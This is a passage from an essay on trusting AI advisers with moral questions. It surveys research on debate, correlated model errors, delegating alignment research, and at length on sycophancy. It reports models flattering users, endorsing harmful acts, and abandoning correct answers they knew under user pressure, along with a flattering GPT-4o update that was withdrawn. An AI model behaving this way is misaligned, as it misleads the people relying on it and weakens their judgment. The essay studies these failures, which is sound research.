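Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In some of these experiments, the debaters had read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helped less when the judge could see the passage too, so part of debate's value came from bringing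 evidence to the judge. On a cognitive island, a novice could read everything the experts have read and still be unable to judge it, so hidden evidence is not the main obstacle there.

Elasky and colleagues therefore gave the judge all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct. They tried five pairings of stronger and weaker models, and adding the critic improved the judge's decisions in three and made no difference in the other two.

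The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just noting them. For example, when the task was to write a program, the critic could name an input that would make the program fail, and the judge could work through that input.

Neither condition is easy to meet on an island. Without an answer key, nobody can confirm that the critic is better than the judge. And if the critic objects that an argument about euthanasia undervalues dignity, the judge has nothing like a failed program to look at. Elasky and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether their results extend to fields where programs can't verify answers.

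Debate has also helped human judges, though not by enough to make them reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant did not improve it. When several judges decided by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

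Random guessing would have been right half the time, so individual judges ended up less than 8 points better than chance, partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily have produced an increase of that size.

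Results were mixed for weaker AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this fall could have been due to chance.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) moves closer to the conditions on an island by using subjective questions. The models argued more persuasively for positions they already favored, which supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It is unclear whether this will hold for highly capable systems. Even if it does, a debate may only show which answer the models favor. If training gave a model a false moral assumption, two copies of that model would share it, and neither would be likely to challenge it.

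### When the models all agree

Instead of making models argue, someone could put the same question to several of them and trust the answer if they all agree. The value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, and they choose among the wrong options at random, an answer they share will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose each model still gets 80% right, but both are wrong on the same 15% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on two-thirds of these. An answer they share will then be right only 88% of the time.

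Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design did this more often, as did more accurate models. Goel and colleagues report a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They warn that as models' mistakes become harder for people to detect, people rely more on AI systems to check one another, while those mistakes are also becoming more alike.

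More recent evidence suggests that paying for better models does not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of AI judge and reports that the two kinds made correlated errors, even in each company's higher-priced or more capable tier.

Researchers need an answer key to measure shared errors, so nobody knows how many errors models share about morality. They may well share many, since their developers draw on many of the same books and websites. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because if two models give the daughter opposite advice, she knows she has to look further.

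### Delegating a whole field

The stakes are higher when people want AI systems to take over an entire field. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work on AI alignment, the problem of making such systems do what people intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people who don't understand the problem can safely hand it over. In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), he recalls that Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a farmer protected his family from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have afforded the farmer's knowledge, but he could not have told the farmer apart from everyone else who claimed to have a remedy.

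In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that the results of outsourcing, including to an AI, depend heavily on how well the client understands the problem. A client who understands it poorly may ask for the wrong thing and then be satisfied with work that only looks good.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work, which is closer to philosophy, and agrees that conceptual work is much harder to evaluate. But he points out that people can evaluate the process that produced an answer as well as the answer itself, for example by studying how a system behaves on questions they can check. He also thinks automated experimental work could help people build systems they have better reason to trust with conceptual work.

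This order is sensible, and it answers part of Wentworth's objection, because a client who can check some of the work isn't as helpless as the king. But evaluating a system by its behavior on checkable questions again assumes that its skill carries over to questions the client can't check. The experimental part may also be harder to delegate than it looks, since Kirgis's agents ran their experiments competently but drew bad conclusions from them.

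The computer scientist Wei Dai worries about what happens if AI skill in testable fields does not carry over to untestable ones. In essays such as *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he argues that people don't understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, which makes it hard to build a machine that does it well. AI could then speed up technology, where experiments provide feedback, much more than philosophy, leaving people with far more power but little more wisdom about how to use it.

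A common reply is that checking work is easier than doing it. Snoswell and colleagues use this principle to argue that good tests of moral reasoning could help developers train better models. The principle clearly holds for a proof that a program such as Lean can check, and often for an argument with a plain mistake. It is much less convincing for a complete philosophical position. Philosophers have checked one another's arguments about free will for more than two thousand years and still disagree about which ones fail.

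The results from Kirgis's AI reviewers leave open whether models could do the checking. The lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, but no final review recommended acceptance, and the human experts also rejected the work. Neither paper was good, so there was no way to tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

A client can partly test long-range strategic advice. If a model produces a fifty-year plan, the client can ask what should happen within the next two years if the reasoning behind it is right, then check whether it does. This would expose some bad plans, though a plan could pass every early test and still fail in its thirtieth year. Moral advice rarely implies such predictions.

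Delegating decisions to AI may also make the client worse at judging its advice. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models can pass on reliable information without reflectively understanding why it is true, and that people who rely on them have less incentive to understand it themselves. If Hila is right, a hospital that left its ethical decisions to a model for twenty years would have fewer people who could notice bad advice.

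### Who wrote the argument

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject philosophy papers written by AI systems. Daily Nous quotes his reasoning in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but says that readers have limited time and often can't judge the details outside their own specialty, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention. Knowing that an expert wrote a text gives them some of that evidence, because experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not be aware of. Someone who merely approves a model's draft may accept an approximate word where she would have chosen a better one if she had written the text herself.

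In the comments, Dale Miller thought that publication in a journal as demanding as *Ethics* was such strong evidence of a paper's quality that its authorship no longer mattered much. Another commenter answered that even the best journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the subject more deeply than the reviewers have. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words, but objected to requiring human authorship because editors have no public way to verify it and would have to trust authors' promises or their own sense of what sounds human.

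Schwitzgebel's argument treats human authorship as a kind of credential, so it depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models, which one commenter challenged. Philosophers who regularly read both human and AI work may be able to judge that claim, but outsiders can't. Schwitzgebel's own experiments with Cushman give outsiders some reason to doubt it, though they tested verdicts on short cases, not the slow work of writing.

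Another commenter, Matthew Braham, asked whether people should ignore an AI system that solved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, or that gave a convincing answer to why conscious experience exists. Mathematicians could check the proof regardless of who wrote it. But readers could judge the answer about consciousness by little except how convincing it was, and a system that can out-argue world champion debaters could probably make even a false answer convincing.

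## AI advisers that agree with their users

A model that can argue well for either side of a question may argue for the side its user prefers. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped visiting his mother because she no longer recognizes him. The chatbot may reply that he is wise to look after himself, but if he had said he felt he ought to keep visiting, it might have praised his devotion. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

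### How approval becomes agreement

The usual explanation for why AI advisers agree with their users starts with a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the preference model, to predict how much people would like any reply. The developer then adjusts the main model so that it becomes more likely to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, agreement raises the score whether or not the user is right.

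In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no feature changed the chance that people would choose a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

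But training can turn a small preference into a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters choose the agreeing one 56% of the time. In a standard mathematical model of this training, the odds that the trained model agrees are

(odds before training) × (0.56 / 0.44)^k,

where k is how hard the developer pushes the model toward high scores. If the model agreed half the time before, it will agree 56% of the time when k is 1 and 92% of the time when k is 10. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this process in general and finds that models drift toward agreement when agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than the others.

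Raters can also reward agreement without sharing the user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then had crowd workers choose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. The workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the preference model used to train Claude 2 rated the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The workers could not use the internet, so they could reward a correction only if they could see that it was right. On a cognitive island, raters may have to judge most answers this way.

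Newer research suggests that human approval is only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Developers train a model first to predict text, then to imitate sample replies, and then on preferences. On all three tests, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic after the imitation stage as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one of those four, it made a model agree more with users' stated opinions, mainly about philosophy. Yang and colleagues note that larger models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the sample replies, so human approval may have had an indirect effect.

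The effect of approval also depends on whose approval it is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between models' replies. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. When users had made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. On the same kinds of claims, raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, favored the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points.

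### The withdrawn update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the update.

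OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. Still, users' approval outweighed the judgment of the few people who had noticed the problem.

### An adviser shaped by its users

The man who admired pick-up artists had to find instructors who shared his opinion of lying. With a sycophantic chatbot, he wouldn't need to search, because it would agree with whatever opinion he stated. Jed could warn his friend about the Halloween costume because Jed's views didn't depend on his friend's approval. If Jed had been paid according to how pleased his friend was, he might have come to like the costume himself.

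Because millions of raters disagree with one another, their biases on particular opinions may cancel out, but their shared preference for being agreed with doesn't cancel out. If a racist rewards a model for agreeing with him and an anti-racist rewards it for agreeing with her, both teach it to agree with its user.

Someone who seeks moral advice from an AI model that tends to agree with its users can meet all three conditions of a runaway echo chamber. First, she may choose to rely on the model to check her judgment. Second, she has no independent check, because the field of morality doesn't provide one. Third, her judgment also shapes the model's advice, to a degree that depends on the product. Her influence is greater if the developer trains the model on users' ratings, or if the model adapts to what it has stored about her.

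Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of such adaptation in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Earlier conversations that revealed personal information also increased it, even when they came from a different user, while long analytical texts slightly reduced it. Models therefore seem to become more agreeable after personal conversation, even when it tells them nothing about the current user.

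### How often models agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behavior 51% of the time on average. When users described harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action.

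Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported a much lower rate for ordinary conversations. It analyzed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not.

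The gap between 9% and 51% does not mean that sycophancy has nearly disappeared. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the forum had condemned, whereas many people who consult Claude have presumably done nothing wrong. Anthropic also used one of its own models to grade the others, though its staff checked a small sample by hand.

AI models do worse in tests where the user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI system play a mistaken user who never gives in. The simulated user began with a question containing a false assumption or a stereotype, then offered a new argument at each turn, for up to 25 turns. A model failed if it stated the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the failure rates, in percent, of four commercial models on 100 questions of each kind.

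| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | False assumption, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Few real users would argue for 25 turns. The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results may be too favorable, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

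The models often failed on questions they could answer correctly. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, they found the correct position in it in 50% to 89% of the failures they analyzed. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in to a user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although it had called agreeing a lie in its reasoning. A model's tested knowledge therefore does not reliably predict what it will tell someone who disagrees with it.

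### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the Reddit forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticized their actions.

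After the live conversations, people whose model had endorsed them rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were than people whose model had criticized them. The endorsed group was also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 50% of the letters participants wrote to the other person after endorsement and in 75% of those written after criticism.

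People also trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They often called it objective or fair. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, participants who believed an AI system had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it affected their judgment of the dispute just as much.

These experiments had no neutral model for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was right, so some participants may have been blameless. A model that persuaded them to apologize would have misled them too.

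The results on trust matter more for the trap because they show why a user might return to an adviser that makes her judgment worse. An Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations, reported in The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, found that in rare cases Claude undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and that those users at first rated the conversations positively.

### When AI advisers disagree

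A popular chatbot could also help people out of the trap. Most people probably choose one for reasons other than its moral views, perhaps because it writes good code or came with their phone, and may then ask it about a quarrel with their brother. Like a colleague or a sister-in-law, it can influence them without first passing their test of moral expertise. If millions of people with different opinions consult the same chatbot, it may also give them some common ground, as a shared unbiased source did in Gentzkow and colleagues' model.

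This argument assumes the model gives everyone much the same advice. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said a single default personality could not suit every ChatGPT user. If users can choose a personality, or the model adapts to them, they again face part of the problem of choosing an adviser.

Cheng and colleagues cite good evidence that a model can change people's minds for the better. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This counts against the idea that people only listen to an AI system that agrees with them.

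Conspiracy theories usually make factual claims. A model can explain to someone who doubts the moon landings why the flag seemed to wave, and that person can check the explanation elsewhere. If a model talked people out of a moral belief just as successfully, that would not show that the new belief was better.

Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic invented conversations about relationships in which users pushed back or gave a one-sided account. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested its models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and was less sycophantic on other topics too. Anthropic says it changed many other things between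 the two models, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

### Telling justified agreement from flattery

A model is wrong if it agrees with a user that seven times eight is 54. But when a daughter says that her father would not have wanted another month on a ventilator, a model that agrees may be flattering her, or she may be right. To measure sycophancy on such questions, researchers first have to decide when agreement is justified.

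Bhattacharjee and colleagues built this decision into their measurements. Their grading program first classifies a user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or based on religion or values. It counts agreement as a failure only when the claim needed correcting. The program's verdicts matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies, so it would tend to reproduce any moral mistake they shared.

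Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit forum's verdicts as their standard. They acknowledge that the verdicts reflect the norms of a particular group, but got similar results with judgments from online workers. For most quarrels about rudeness or broken promises, this standard is probably good enough. But when nearly a whole community is mistaken, as in the slaveholding town, a model that sided with the one person who was right would count as sycophantic.

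The high rate Anthropic found for spirituality is hard to interpret for the same reason. The grader looked for willingness to push back and speak frankly, but when a widow says she feels her husband's presence, it isn't obvious what a frank reply would be.

This uncertainty also limits training against sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a penalty that lowers the reward for agreeing just enough to stop training from making the model more agreeable. In the earlier example, the model would keep agreeing half the time, which would be too little if users were right on about 80% of their questions and too much if they were right on about 20%. Where nobody knows how often users are right, a developer could easily produce a model that objects too often, and users might mistake its objections for independent judgment.

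### Changing only the user's view

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by keeping the case the same and changing only what the user says about it. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the researchers added that they really liked the text, and more negative feedback when they added that they really disliked it. Researchers can tell that this shift is unwarranted without knowing how good the text is, because the user's opinion of a text doesn't change its quality.

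The same method works for moral questions. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a user asks whether it is wrong not to tip when picking up food. The model answered no in 14 of 15 attempts when the user gave no opinion, but yes in 4 of 5 when the user added that the person who didn't tip was in the wrong.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent verdicts on Reddit posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict least often, but it still went from blaming the writer to excusing them in 27.7% of cases. It never changed in the other direction, which would be unlikely if the changes were random.

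Researchers can also test for sycophancy by giving a model an account of a dispute from each person's side. Yang and colleagues used 1,591 such pairs from a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which counts a model as sycophantic if it excuses the narrator in both accounts. This is good evidence of sycophancy when one of the two people must be at fault, but sometimes neither is. Follow-up questions are not a reliable remedy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which tested relationship advice, found that they could reduce some kinds of flattery while making models side more strongly with the user's moral view.

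A model can be right to change its verdict when a user disagrees, because the user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model is 60% sure that an act was acceptable, and the user, who is right 70% of the time on such questions, says it was wrong. The model's confidence should fall to about 39%, so it should change its answer. If it had been 95% sure, its confidence should fall only to 89%. On a cognitive island nobody knows how reliable the user is, so a small shift is hard to criticize. It is much harder to defend a near-complete reversal in response to one anonymous person's unexplained opinion, as in the tipping example.

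These tests also can't show which of a model's two verdicts was right. Because they test for consistency, a model that kept to the same wrong verdict with every user would pass.

Ordinary users can still apply the method. The daughter could describe her father's case without saying what she thinks, or she could say in one conversation that she leans toward treatment and in another that she leans against it. If the AI agrees with her both times, she should give its advice little weight.

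Ruth, the school principal, would learn more from a model's agreement if she kept her opinion to herself until it answered. Suppose she is right about 70% of complaints and the model would be right about 90% if it judged for itself, with errors independent of hers. Suppose also that if she gives her opinion first, the model repeats it half the time. They will then agree on 83 of 100 complaints and be right about 80% of those. If she asks before giving her opinion, they will agree on only 66 but be right about 95% of those. The model's disagreement is equally informative either way, since it is right in 79% of the cases where they differ.

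To get the better advice, Ruth has to describe each complaint without revealing what she thinks of it. That is hard if she has already decided a parent is being unreasonable, because she may mention his shouting but leave out the broken appointment that caused it.
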